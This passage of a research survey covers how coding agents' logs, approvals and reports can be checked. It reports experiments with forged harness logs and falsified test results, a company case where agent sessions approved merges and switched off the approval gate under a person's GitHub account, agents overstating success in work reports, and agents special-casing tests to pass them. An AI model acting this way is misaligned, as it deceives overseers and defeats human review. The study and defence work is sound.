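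Reports also omit attacks nobody has discovered. Orion's backdoor went unnoticed for about nine months, and Freund found the one in xz because it slowed down his logins. A malicious release that caused no delays and broke no tests might still be in use with a valid attestation. Many of the reports come from companies that sell detection tools, including StepSecurity, Socket and AIR, which have reason to publicise attacks their products caught. Most of the quoted detection times also come from these companies.

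Honest mistakes rarely lead to a report of this kind. If somebody discovers that the rate limiter allows 300 requests a minute, the team will fix it in another commit, and no security company will write about the attestations. Attack reports therefore can't be used to estimate how often a change with a valid record is wrong by mistake.

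## An experiment on detecting false agent records

For *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) deliberately falsified coding agents' logs, so they knew how many records were false and could count those that a check missed. The title refers to the courtroom rule that a party can't establish a fact by offering its own out-of-court statement. An agent's log is that kind of statement, because the harness that writes it is part of the system under investigation. Zhao and colleagues proved that sealing a log can't reveal an entry the harness left out, so the experiment also tested other checks.

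### Sixteen frameworks

Dai and colleagues audited the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, OpenHands, cline and aider. They left out Anthropic's Claude Code because it has no public source code at a fixed version. They looked for a log that an outsider can check against something the framework did not write itself, so a hash chain that the framework computes over its own entries doesn't count. None of the sixteen had such a log, but three partly met this standard. Two of these, cline and moatless-tools, keep a separate append-only audit log but rewrite or delete their session records in normal operation. The third, deepseek-harness, adds a checksum to its own session record.

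To score the frameworks, Claude Sonnet 5 read each one three times for each property and had to quote a file and line for every score. DeepSeek V4 Pro repeated the audit and also found no such log. People checked only 33 scores, all on other properties, and agreed with Claude on 26, just under the researchers' 80% minimum. The result therefore depends on models reading code correctly, although any maintainer could refute it by pointing to a file that implements such a log. It describes the frameworks as they were in August 2026 or earlier, without any recorder that a company might add.

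### Runs, readers and altered copies

Five of the frameworks (aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent) each attempted fourteen repair tasks twice, for a total of 140 runs. Eight tasks recreate failures from real production systems in small new repositories. In one, a "dry run" option that should change nothing still writes data. The other six tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in open-source Python projects. Each task has a test that fails until the bug is fixed, and each run had a seven-minute limit.

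The agents in this primary set used Claude Sonnet 5. A second set of 140 runs used DeepSeek V4 Pro, and a third set of 84 runs, on three of the harnesses, used GPT-5.5. A sandbox kept its own record of every run. A proxy copied all traffic between the harness and the model, and a tracing tool logged which processes started and which files changed.

Readers who had not seen a run then received the harness's log and two files from the researchers: the failing test's output from before the run and the final diff, which shows the changed lines. They had to list the agent's steps, name the fault it had worked on, say whether it had fixed the fault, and judge whether anyone had altered the log. The readers were three models (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro), and smaller groups of people did parts of the same work.

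For the last question, the researchers made 115 altered copies of logs from the primary runs, each with one entry deleted, rewritten or invented. The first versions were too easy to spot. When Claude was shown an original log and its altered copy side by side, it picked the altered one 84% of the time, partly because invented entries reused the identifiers and timestamps of real ones. After five rounds of repairs, its accuracy fell to 57.5%, which is not significantly better than guessing.

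Dai and colleagues registered the design before any run and their predictions before each later experiment. Of the 59 later predictions, 45 held exactly as written. They chose a few measures after seeing results, including the rule that two of three model graders must accept an answer.

### What readers could tell from the log

| Reader | Named the fault | Flagged altered copies | Flagged clean copies | Evidence it called corroborated | Evidence that was corroborated |
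|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 49% | 5% | 87% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 85% | 42% | 96% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 49% | 20% | 94% | 48% |
| People, by majority | 11 of 14 runs | 37% | 10% | not measured | not measured |

The models were fairly good at naming the fault, and the log clearly helped. Claude named the fault in 17% of runs when it had only the final code. The true rates may be somewhat lower than those in the table, because people accepted 12 of the 25 answers they regraded, while the model graders had accepted 18 of them.

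Each reader also had to quote excerpts as evidence. Software looked up who had written each excerpt and counted it as corroborated if the agent hadn't written it. In one log, for example, a tool's output showed that a test file was unchanged, and the agent then wrote "All checks pass". Only the tool's output counts as corroborated. All three models overrated their evidence by this measure, Gemini by 55 percentage points.

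Even a corroborated excerpt may be tool output that the harness recorded falsely. Only 16 to 22% of the excerpts came from text that the harness had not written, and all of those came from the two files that the researchers had added. The share was 49 to 70% for the question about the fault. It was only 2 to 9% for the agent's steps, so readers had little evidence independent of the harness about what had happened between the failing test and the final diff.

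Gemini detected the most altered copies, but it also flagged two in five unaltered ones. Claude detected about half of the altered copies and flagged about 5% of the unaltered ones. It detected invented entries more often (66%) than deleted ones (39%). If few logs are altered, even a 5% false alarm rate can make most flags wrong. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 logs are altered (an invented figure). Claude would flag about 5 of the 10 and about 51 of the 990 unaltered logs, so only 5 of its 56 flags would be right. Gemini would flag about 9 altered logs and 413 unaltered ones.

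*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows that a detection rate can be misleading without the false-alarm rate. A small model judged simulated customer-support runs from only the request and the final reply. It appeared to detect 34 to 76% of four kinds of fault, but these faults didn't change the reply, so the model was given the same text as for the clean runs and flagged those just as often. When the same model was given the steps and had to check each one, it flagged every such fault and none of 100 clean runs. Better instructions can therefore help a reader a great deal if the evidence is in the log, but they can't help with an entry that the harness deleted without a trace.

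### Comparing the log with an outside ledger

Dai and colleagues stored what the sandbox had seen in a ledger, an append-only table outside the harness. They then compared the ledger and the log unit by unit, where a unit is one message from the model, one set of arguments for a tool, or one tool output sent to the model. If L is the set of units in the ledger and R the set in the log, the comparison computes two differences:

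L \ R = units that passed between harness and model but are missing from the log
R \ L = units in the log that never passed between them

To test this, the researchers modified aider so that it wrote false logs as it ran. In 14 runs, it left out the model's first reply. The proxy had copied that reply into the ledger, so it appeared in L \ R. In 14 other runs, aider added a paragraph at the end in which the agent seemed to report that it had run the whole test suite again and everything had passed. The model had never written this, so the paragraph appeared in R \ L. (A rewritten entry can appear in both differences, with the old text missing from the log and the new text missing from the ledger.)

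The comparison detected all 28 false logs. A hash chain over the harness's own log passed verification in all 28 cases, because it had hashed whatever the harness wrote. A collector that relied on the harness's transcript, as Kainan and Hershman allow, would have signed all 28 false session logs.

When Claude described the runs with the invented paragraph, it quoted the paragraph every time and attributed it to the agent. When the researchers asked directly whether the log was faithful, Claude objected to all 14 of these logs, apparently because they contained no output from the supposed test run. But it also objected to 5 of 13 honest logs, and it objected to logs with a missing reply only slightly more often (7 of 14).

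### Results on new logs

The comparison found 98 of the 115 altered copies that the readers had judged. However, the researchers had written some of the comparison's rules while looking at those copies, and they scored each copy against a clean version of the same log, which an auditor would not have. The later tests removed both advantages.

| Logs | Alterations found | Clean logs falsely flagged |
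|---|---|---|
| Second set, driven by DeepSeek | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, then 1 after more exemptions |
| Third set, driven by GPT-5.5 | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Third set with cline and opencode added | 116 of 122 | 0 of 140 |

An auditor working with an unfamiliar harness might face false alarms like these 37. Harnesses legitimately log some entries that they never send to the model. SWE-agent, for example, logs the output of the agent's last command but doesn't send it to the model, because the run is over by then. This caused 27 of the 37 alarms. Dai and colleagues had named three kinds of exempt entry in advance. After reading the logs, they extended the list to seven, which left one false alarm. Because they fitted the list to those logs, this result is weak evidence of how many false alarms new logs would produce.

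The third set is better evidence, because the researchers fixed all the rules before the first run. The rules raised no false alarms on 140 clean logs, so the true false-alarm rate for these harnesses is probably below about 2%, although the logs come from only fourteen tasks and aren't fully independent of one another. The count of 116 includes one correction. The registered scoring script couldn't read opencode's database export properly and counted only three of its eight deletions as detected. With the export decoded, the comparison found all eight. The rules were also strict enough to catch mismatches. When the researchers compared 199 clean logs with ledgers from different tasks, the rules flagged every log, but they flagged only one when the logs were compared with the right ledgers.

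The "no false alarm" result covers only invented entries. The search for missing entries flagged 15 of the 84 clean logs in the third set, all from SWE-agent, and the gaps it found were real. Of the 412 tool calls that the model had made under SWE-agent, 37 were missing from the saved logs. In most of these cases, the model had requested several tools at once, which SWE-agent refuses, and the harness kept no record of the refused calls.

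Across the three sets, 33 of 365 unaltered logs either lacked something the model had produced or presented the harness's text as the model's. SWE-agent wrote 31 of the 33, so these errors come mostly from one program and their frequency is not a general rate. They still show that an owner may need an independent record even if everyone involved is honest.

### A failed test reported as passed

The ledger's text comparison misses a kind of false report that matters for code. If a harness runs a test that fails but reports a pass to both the model and the log, L and R contain the same words, because the harness did send the model that false report. Both differences are therefore empty.

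Dai and colleagues built this case with mini-SWE-agent. When the task's test failed, their modified harness replaced the output with a passing summary before it reached the model or the log. They detected this using exit codes, the numbers that programs return to the operating system when they end. A test runner returns zero only if the tests passed. The sandbox's tracing tool read the exit code directly from the operating system, where the harness couldn't change it, and a check compared it with the result in the log. The false report occurred in 11 of 14 runs. The check caught all 11 and flagged none of 14 ordinary runs.

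The exit code works because it comes from where the test ran, while the proxy receives only what the harness passes on. But the exit code has to be matched to the right step in the log, and a process number doesn't show whether the process belongs to the main agent, a sub-agent or unrelated work (*ExecWeave*, 2026). *ExecWeave* therefore argues for keeping both what the agent reported and what the machine recorded, and treating them as different kinds of fact.

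The agents fixed the bug in 12 of the 14 runs, even though most had received false test results. The researchers had expected at least half to fail. In the two runs that failed, Claude, acting as a reader, correctly said that the bug remained when it saw only the log. When it also saw the ledger, it wrongly said both times that the agent had fixed the bug. Two runs are weak evidence, but an accurate copy of a false test result might make a reader more confident in that result.

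### What the ledger misses

The ledger is independent of the harness but not of the operator, who runs both. In the earlier runs, the harness could have bypassed the proxy or written its own ledger entries. For the third set, the researchers blocked all network access except through the proxy and gave the two writers separate database accounts. They also asked the model provider for its stored copies of the calls, which would reveal any edits the operator had made to the ledger. For the first three harnesses, all 708 copies matched. For cline and opencode, the provider returned only 73% of the copies, so the remaining calls had no record outside the operator's control.

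The exemptions can also let false entries go undetected. Two of the 66 alterations were missed. In one of them, the researchers had changed FAILED to PASSED in the last tool output of a run, which the rules exempt because it never goes back to the model. An exit code would have contradicted the false entry if one had been collected.

A forger can also reuse true statements. Suppose the model truthfully writes that every test passes and then makes another edit. A copy of that sentence placed after the edit would be false, but its words would still match the ledger. Dai and colleagues gave DeepSeek the rules and the ledger and had it try to insert one invented entry into each of 100 logs. All 65 attempts with new text failed, and all 35 that reused real text succeeded. In a second round, a stricter rule that limits how often a log may repeat a unit caught every attempt. It also flagged 2 of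 21 clean cline logs that the original rule had passed.

The runs lasted at most seven minutes, whereas real agents may work for hours on large codebases, with people joining in. The test in which the harness wrote false logs as it ran used only aider, which made a single reply per run. Claude Sonnet 5 served as the agents' model, a reader, the auditor and the judge of whether alterations were too obvious, so any weakness it has could affect several results. The overhead seems bearable. The proxy added about a millisecond per call, and the ledger as stored took up 2.8 times as much space as the log.

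No other team seems to have repeated the experiment yet. The nearest earlier work is *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026), a benchmark of 64 constructed cases about whether the evidence is sufficient to answer a specific question about an agent's decision. Scoring methods that only checked whether an audit record existed regularly overstated what the evidence supported. This result agrees with the findings of Dai and colleagues, but the benchmark doesn't test their ledger.

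### Accurate logs of failed repairs

The comparison found no mismatch in either direction between the ledger and aider's 28 unaltered logs from the primary runs. In 9 of those runs, the task's test still failed afterwards. Their logs matched the ledger because they accurately recorded what the agent did, even though it had not fixed the bug.

In the experiment with false test results, 10 of 14 runs with honest logs fixed the bug, as did 12 of 14 with the modified harness. The difference is too small to mean anything, but it doesn't suggest that runs with honest logs produced better code. The quality of a reader's evidence didn't depend on whether the agent succeeded either. On the primary runs, 69% of Claude's excerpts were corroborated when the agent had fixed the bug and 67% when it hadn't.

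When readers had access to the ledger, the share of their excerpts that came from text the harness had not written rose by 12 percentage points for Claude and 5 for the other two models. They diagnosed the runs about as well as before, and the share of runs in which they named the fault changed by no more than about two points.

In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave Claude models tasks with visible tests that no correct program could pass, and kept a signed log of every tool call outside the agent's reach. In 55 runs, the agent made the tests pass anyway by adding a special case for the failing input. Fixed rules applied to the log, such as checking whether the agent had edited the tests, caught 27 of the 55. A model that read the log and judged the code caught all 55. Each method also flagged 5 of 202 honest runs. The same model caught all 55 from only a closing report that the agent wrote on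 request, so the signed log wasn't essential for these cases. Ghosh concludes that an outside record can give a judge evidence but can't replace the judge.

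## What approval records show about human oversight

In most teams, a colleague judges a code change by reading the pull request, then approves it. The hosting platform records which account approved which commit, and when. Neither the agent nor its harness writes this entry, so it looks like the independent record that Zhao and colleagues ask for. Auditors, standards bodies and lawmakers want evidence that people oversee what AI systems do, and approvals are easy to collect. For the rate limiter, the approval was the only entry that involved a second person's account.

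### What the rules require

SOC 2 is an audit of how well a service company protects its customers' data, based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. One criterion, CC8.1, covers changes to software. Manji (2026) summarises it in *Who Approved This?* as an expectation that a company authorise, test, approve and implement changes in a controlled way. The criterion doesn't require a second person to review each change, and the company chooses what evidence to offer. Manji's employer, the London startup Bashi AI, chose to offer an approval from an account other than the change author's. An auditor can then pick any change and look up who approved it and whether the tests ran first.

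A careful reading of the code would be good evidence of control, but reading leaves no record, so a company gives its auditor the recorded approval instead. The platform can confirm only that the approval came from a different account than the one that submitted the code. An auditor who accepts this record as sufficient is treating the approval as proof of an adequate review, even if nobody claims that it is.

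SLSA's *Source* requirements are stricter about who approves, since level 4 requires two trusted humans to agree. Code approved for one branch also generally needs a new review before it moves to another. A platform can enforce agreement by comparing accounts, but it has no comparable way to check what the reviewers looked at. Two-person review is meant to make it more likely that the code reflects the organisation's intent, and it probably does, but a level 4 record doesn't show that either person understood the code.

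The EU AI Act comes closest to regulating what the overseer understands. Under Article 14, as Zhao and colleagues summarise it, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically, but an approval in a log looks the same whether the overseer resisted automation bias or gave in to it. A company would need other evidence that it meets Article 14, such as how much time its overseers have and how often they reject what the system proposes.

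Neither duty applies yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, but an amending regulation postponed them, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. An agent that writes code for a web service probably falls outside both groups, but a recruitment program it helps to write may fall within one of them.

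A draft internet standard addresses the narrower question of when a user's click counts as permission. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS) built from existing login standards. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has since adopted the proposal and replaced it with a draft named after AIMS.

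Suppose an agent tries to delete a database and asks the user to confirm in its chat window. Under the draft, as in Zhao and colleagues' email case, a click in that window is not authorization. The agent needs a grant from the authorization server, which can first ask the user through a separate channel, such as a phone notification.

The grant still doesn't show what the user understood. Zhao and colleagues also point out that the draft requires audit entries to include the requested action but not its details, such as the recipient of an email. An entry for a code approval could therefore meet the requirement without identifying the exact commit. The draft creates no legal duty. Kasselman and colleagues add that the notification protocol is poorly suited to questions that arise mid-task, when a coding agent is most likely to ask one.

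### Twelve weeks of merges at Bashi AI

Bashi AI makes software that reads borrowers' financial documents and drafts credit memos for lenders. Prospective clients wanted to know how it protected those documents, so it began preparing for a SOC 2 audit. Manji, the technical lead, runs many sessions of Anthropic's Claude Code at once. Some write code, one reviews colleagues' pull requests and submits approvals, and another merges code. No agent had its own GitHub account. Manji's sessions used his, and the two other engineers' sessions used theirs.

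Manji examined all 786 pull requests that the team merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026, and associated 657 of them (84%) with agents. Counting only explicit markers, such as co-author trailers, would have found 229 of the 657, about a third. He attributed the other 428 to agents because they came from his account. Session transcripts survived for 342 of those, and he found an agent's command behind 330.

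To find out whether the team had followed its own rule, Manji defined a core gate property and recomputed it for every merge. Let h be the last commit in the pull request before the merge. The property has two parts:

approved(h) = an account other than the author's approved h before the merge, this was that account's latest review, and nothing had cancelled it
checked(h) = the latest run of the required tests on h to start before the merge had also finished and passed before the merge

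core gate = approved(h) and checked(h)

The script reads GitHub's records of reviews and test runs, including every repeat of a run, so an earlier failure stays visible after a later pass. It ignores whether GitHub's merge gate was on at the time. On a protected branch with the gate on, the property should hold automatically, so the calculation is most useful for finding merges the gate missed. The results below leave out 63 automatic library updates.

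| Period | Merges | Approval on h | Passing tests on h | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September | 391 | 105 | 379 | 103 |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 | 55 | 41 |
| Enforced, from 3 October, all branches | 273 | 267 | 267 | 267 |
| Enforced, main branch only | 263 | 263 | 263 | 263 |

During the setup period, administrators could merge without an approval, and usually did. The tests had passed before 97% of merges, so nearly all the missing evidence was evidence of review.

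The transition period included a security emergency, during which agents switched the gate off for individual merges. On 29 September, shortly before the emergency began, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the number ten seconds later. Of the 18 merges made without prior approval during the transition period, 14 got an approval afterwards and four never did. Agent sessions made every change to the gate's settings that Manji found in the transcripts. His agents could use his GitHub account both to approve changes and to suspend the rule that required approvals.

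All six exceptions in the enforced period came from one command. Agents had built a redesign as a stack of eight pull requests, each based on the branch of the one below, and an engineer had approved all eight with written comments. The session that handled merges then combined the upper seven in 58 seconds. Each merge changed the last commit of the next pull request, so six of the approvals no longer matched the latest commits, and the tests on the new commits started 8 to 11 minutes after the merges. The gate didn't cover these working branches, and combining a stack this way was the intended method. The combined change of 1,325 lines was approved again and passed its tests before it entered main. GitHub nevertheless lists seven merges by the technical lead. Its records don't show whether the engineer read the combined change as closely as the separate parts.

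All 263 merges into main in the enforced period had the property. For 192 of them, the approval came from an engineer's account. For the other 71, or 27%, the only valid approval came from Manji's account, and agent sessions had submitted all of those approvals. On 57 of the 71, the engineer's pull request also carried agent markers. In those 57 cases, one agent had built the change and another had submitted the approval, but GitHub recorded one colleague approving another's work.

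### Why 71 approvals are not 71 missing decisions

Manji sometimes decided to accept a change himself and had a session pass on his decision. At other times he let a session decide, with instructions to look hard for faults. He did not record which merges were which, and GitHub shows the same entry for both, so anywhere from 0 to 71 of these merges could have been accepted without a person deciding.

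Zhao and colleagues' lemma about identical records applies directly. The records would be the same whether Manji decided on all 71 merges or on none, so a sound rule that uses only those records must return "undecidable" for the claim "a person decided on every merge". Their proofs also assume that when an independent party records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave it. This assumption failed at Bashi, so an auditor who relied on it could have returned "supported" without good grounds.

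Manji matched each approval or merge in GitHub to a command in a session transcript. He checked 30 random matches by hand, and 29 were right. The matches are good evidence that a session submitted the approval, but they don't show who decided to submit it. He proposes recording that decision too, and warns that a note the agent can write itself would not be independent evidence.

Human review isn't proven for the other 192 merges either, so the results can't be read as 192 merges with a human reviewer and 71 without. Manji couldn't check whether agents had submitted any of the engineers' approvals, because the transcripts were on the engineers' own machines. One of the two engineers reported using review agents.

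Even if no human made a decision on a change, a model had reviewed it, in most cases with a script that blocked approval unless every test on the exact commit had passed. A human decision also wouldn't guarantee that the review was adequate. The study didn't measure how many faults the two groups of changes contained, so it gives no reason to think that the 71 were worse.

By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 had reached the live product, where an auditor would be most likely to look. Manji expects an auditor to read those approvals as the technical lead's decisions, and plans to disclose in the company's system description that agents submitted them. No auditor has yet examined the evidence.

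### Failed tests recorded as passing, and conditions that the gate ignored

On 1 October, during the security emergency, the gate was off and a merge script was the only remaining check. After a failed test job ran again, the script read the pull request's combined status, a summary of several results, instead of the required test on the last commit. It treated the tests as passed and merged four pull requests, and the team's change log wrongly recorded all four as passing. Three had a failed run, and no run on the fourth had started before the merge. The faulty test depended on the date and was also failing on main that day, so the failures may have had nothing to do with the four changes. The script now reads the required test's result.

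Two approvals on 16 October, just after the study's cutoff, went wrong in a different way. An engineer approved two pull requests that agents had built, on condition that somebody fix a figure that would otherwise have passed as valid. The engineer put the condition in the review text, but the gate checks only whether a review is an approval. It counted both, and the changes merged through Manji's GitHub account without the fix. The engineer later opened a separate pull request to make one of the repairs.

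The reviewer had found a real problem, but the gate counted these approvals the same as those from a reviewer who had found nothing. Requesting changes on GitHub instead would have blocked the merge, and Manji now recommends doing so whenever an approval has a condition attached.

### When the engineers found review useful

Manji asked his two engineers whether they had read and understood every changed line of pull requests built by agents. One gave a score of 3 out of 5 and the other gave a 4. The engineer who gave the 3 has review agents read the changes, run the tests and draft the review, then checks the agents' findings, reads the exact text that will go out and decides whether to approve. The platform records all of this as one approval. A person who checks an agent's findings may also miss whatever the agent missed.

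Neither engineer could reliably tell whether a colleague or an agent had written a pull request; they rated their knowledge of this at 2 and 3 out of 5. The first engineer said that knowing makes no difference to the review. Kroah-Hartman, by contrast, wanted the Linux kernel's AI tag because he reviewed patches involving AI differently.

Some approvals involved almost no review. GitHub cancels an approval when a new commit arrives, and in the last three weeks of the study this happened 106 times, on a quarter of pull requests. In 29 cases, the new commit only brought the branch up to date with main. The first engineer described approving an unchanged diff again as "close to zero effort". The rule sensibly guards against someone slipping in code after the review, but it also adds approvals to the record that involve little scrutiny.

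Both engineers said that review had mattered when they tested a change against something outside the diff. One ran a new test five times on a local machine. It failed three times, although it had passed on the server, and the fix went in before the merge. The other tried boundary values, inputs at the edge of what a program should accept. Both found less value in reading the diff alone or confirming what the automatic tests had already shown. For example, a reviewer who read only the rate limiter's diff would see a counter that works, because the number of servers doesn't appear in the changed lines.

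Two answers are weak evidence, especially because the respondents were answering their manager and could easily be identified. But the pattern is plausible, and GitHub's records contain traces of two of the examples.

The study covers only one company, one repository and three people, and the enforced period lasted two weeks. Manji directed the agents, held administrator rights, chose which incidents to record and wrote the paper with help from Claude. The code and transcripts are confidential, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis. The figure of 27% is therefore no guide to how often this happens elsewhere. The mechanism probably applies elsewhere, though, because any platform will record an agent's action as a person's if the agent uses that person's login.

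### Proposed repairs

Manji's main proposals each deal with part of the problem.

| Repair | What it would establish | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Give agents their own identities | Whether an agent or a person's account submitted an approval | Who told the agent to submit it |
| Reserve approval credentials for people | That an agent could not have met the rule by itself | Whether the person read the change or repeated an agent's verdict |
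| State what an approval means | What the reviewer claims to have done | Whether the reviewer did it, and whether it was enough |
| Let only people change the gate's settings | That an agent did not switch the rule off | Whether a person had a good reason to switch it off |

Giving agents separate identities doesn't guarantee human review on GitHub, because an identity that can open pull requests can also submit reviews. An agent with its own account could approve another agent's work, and the approval might count. Manji suggests a code-owners file, which names the accounts whose approval a change needs. If the file lists only people, agents can still comment and submit approvals, but those approvals don't meet the requirement. GitHub's new record of which account uploaded a commit is also limited, since an agent using an engineer's login would appear there as the engineer.

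Reserving credentials for people works only if agents can't use them. A person who stays logged in on the machine where the agent runs may have given the agent the same access. The phone notification in the AIMS draft is one way to avoid this, because the agent has no access to the phone. It would have settled the question about the 71 merges, but it would have interrupted Manji 71 times. Someone who gets that many requests may start approving them without looking.

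Approval records would be more accurate if they stated what an approval means. According to the first engineer, an approval at Bashi means that a person checked the agents' findings and accepted the change, without necessarily reading every line. A company that recorded this definition would give its auditor a weaker assurance than the word "approved" suggests, although the review itself would be no weaker.

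Most of these repairs are untested. Only the corrected merge script was in place during the study, and agents were still using Manji's account three days after the study ended. Even with every repair made, the rate limiter could still pass review, because a colleague with a private credential could check the review agent's findings and follow the company's definition of an approval exactly without ever thinking about the number of servers.

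### Approvals by models and review at high volume

GitHub administrators can now let approvals from its AI reviewer, Copilot, count towards those required to merge a pull request, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). They can allow this everywhere or only for certain files. The option is off by default, and a new commit cancels Copilot's approval as it would a person's. Every Copilot review also includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready, but the assessment alone doesn't count towards a merge.

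These records identify the approver more accurately than the 71 at Bashi, because they name Copilot. But if a repository requires one approval and Copilot supplies it, the change can be merged without a second person. If an agent wrote the change under its own identity, there may be no person involved. Such a change would meet the repository's rule but still fall short of SLSA's level 4. A report that 100% of merges had the required approval would look the same before and after an administrator turned the option on.

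GitHub has a stricter rule for pull requests that its own coding agent writes. The person who assigned the task can't supply the required approval, according to GitHub's *reviewing a pull request created by copilot*. The rule treats that person as a coauthor of the work. GitHub does not say in its notice about Copilot's approvals whether Copilot could supply the required approval instead.

A second approval adds most when the second reviewer misses different faults from the first. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, both will miss 4% of faults (0.2 × 0.2). If they always miss the same faults, that share stays at 20%. Two sessions of one model probably have more misses in common than two people do, but the record shows two approvals in either case.

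The pressure to let models approve changes comes from the number of changes. Anthropic merged about 2,500 a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September, and it replaced Git with its own version control system to cope (Anthropic, 2026). If a person spent five minutes on each of 30,000 changes, the reviews would take 2,500 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 300 people. A member of the Claude Code team writes in Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* that other engineering leaders often ask how humans keep up with the reviews.

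According to Manji, Anthropic says that its engineers review the intent of a change rather than every line, and that automated testing now takes place after the merge and before deployment. He also notes that, as of March, Anthropic's review agents commented on nearly every internal pull request but did not approve any. Willison reports that the Claude Code team still reviews critical changes by hand but relies increasingly on automated review for the product's outer layers.

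This may be a sensible use of people's time, but it changes what their approvals mean. The rate limiter was intended to hold each account to 100 requests a minute, as the service's owner wanted, so a reviewer who judged only the intent would have been right to approve it. If tests run after a merge, the merge fails Manji's core gate property even if nothing reaches customers untested, so an auditor would have to check the evidence at deployment instead.

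### Whether people read a mark of origin as a mark of truth

Relying on these records would do less harm if auditors and reviewers understood exactly what each one establishes. Experiments on other kinds of provenance suggest that people sometimes, but not always, understand what provenance information establishes.

Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, showed 595 people in the United States and Britain images and videos from social media, with and without information about where they came from. As its designers hoped, the information often lowered people's trust in deceptive media, especially when it revealed that somebody had combined several pictures. But when the provenance record was incomplete or invalid, some participants stopped believing honest media too. They confused the credibility of the record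 with the credibility of the media, much as someone might mistake a valid signature for evidence that code is correct.

Other results are more reassuring. Vaidya, Votipka and colleagues (2019), in *Does Being Verified Make You More Credible?*, tested the badge that Twitter then gave to accounts whose owners it had authenticated. In two online experiments, with 748 and 2,041 participants, the badge had no significant effect on whether people would share or act on a tweet from an unfamiliar account. Most participants could distinguish whether an account was genuine from whether its statements were true.

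The padlock in a web browser is a closer technical match, because it depends on a valid certificate. It means the connection is secure, not that the site is honest. Google's Chrome team reported in *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) that only 11% of participants in its 2021 research understood precisely what the padlock meant. Nearly all phishing sites also had one. Google replaced the padlock with a neutral settings icon.

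None of these studies involved people reviewing code, and professional programmers may do better than members of the public. Tang and colleagues' laboratory study did involve code, but its label named a model as the author. That is a reason for suspicion, unlike a mark of validity such as the "Verified" badge GitHub shows beside commits with a valid signature. A direct test would give two groups of reviewers the same faulty pull request, show the badge to only one group, and count how many people in each group found the fault.

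## How often agents' reports and tests match their work

Agents usually end a session with a short report of what they changed and which tests passed. A reviewer with many changes to approve may read little else. A harness can sign the report and test results along with the rest of the session. In 2026, several research groups compared agents' reports and tests with the work itself, and their results suggest how far a reviewer can rely on the signed report and test results.

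### Three ways a signed result can mislead

Suppose the record for the rate limiter contains the sentence "the test of the limit passed". The sentence is false if the agent ran no test or the test failed. If it is true, the test may still be weak, as in the constructed case, where it started only one server. The agent may also have run a good test on a different revision, perhaps just before a final edit that broke the limit.

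| Failure | Result of the signature check | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| False report | Valid | The real output of the test, or a second run |
| True report of a weak test | Valid | A test that the faulty code fails |
| True report of a good test on another revision | Valid | Comparing the revision tested with the revision delivered |

The signature check detects none of the three problems, but other parts of a signed record can help with two of them. If the log contains the test's real output, a reader can compare the report with it, unless the harness falsified the output too. If the test result includes the digest of the code it ran on, a computer can compare that with the digest in the pull request. If the test is weak, the record may not contain any mismatch.

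### Reports from real sessions

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They drew 500 sessions at random and took one report from each session that had any. They then removed reports that were out of scope or unclear, which left 435. One author compared the claims in each report with the session's earlier messages and tool outputs, and another verified the result. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records supported, but a missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful.

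By this standard, 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. The paper's error rates for its automatic detector imply that a smaller share of individual claims were unfaithful, about a fifth of the 2,356 in the detector's test. The share of reports is higher because each had nearly six of these claims on average, and a report was counted if even one was unfaithful.

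Yang and colleagues sorted a separate set of 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. Overstated success was the most common problem, at 69.3%. Misreported observations made up 13.3%, faulty technical explanations 12.4%, and evidence credited to the wrong source, object or revision 8.3% (a few claims fell into more than one group). Users probably notice a fix that doesn't work more readily than a wrong count, so overstated success may make up a smaller share of the errors that nobody challenged.

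In one of these cases, a user reported that a program's database tables were missing. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create them, and wrote that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program looked for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined the routine only when challenged, and found that it discarded every chunk of database commands because each chunk began with a comment.

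The agent had really made the edit, but the claim about its effect was false.

Whether a report is false or merely rests on a weak test sometimes depends on its wording. Another agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program that would load it, and the plugin started in 19 milliseconds. The agent then reported that the plugin should "start normally", but it hung on the user's next try. If the agent had reported only the result with the stand-in, the report would have been true even though the plugin still hung for the user.

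Sorting out a challenged claim took a median of three further messages from the user and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. The means were higher, at 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes, because a few cases took much longer.

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses the model GPT-6 Astra to compare a report with the session's records, based on the categories of error they had found. They compared it with the same model given a one-line request to find unfaithful claims.

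| Method | Unfaithful claims found | Flags that were right | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 87% | 91% | 93.06% |
| One-line request | 60% | 79% | 80.42% |

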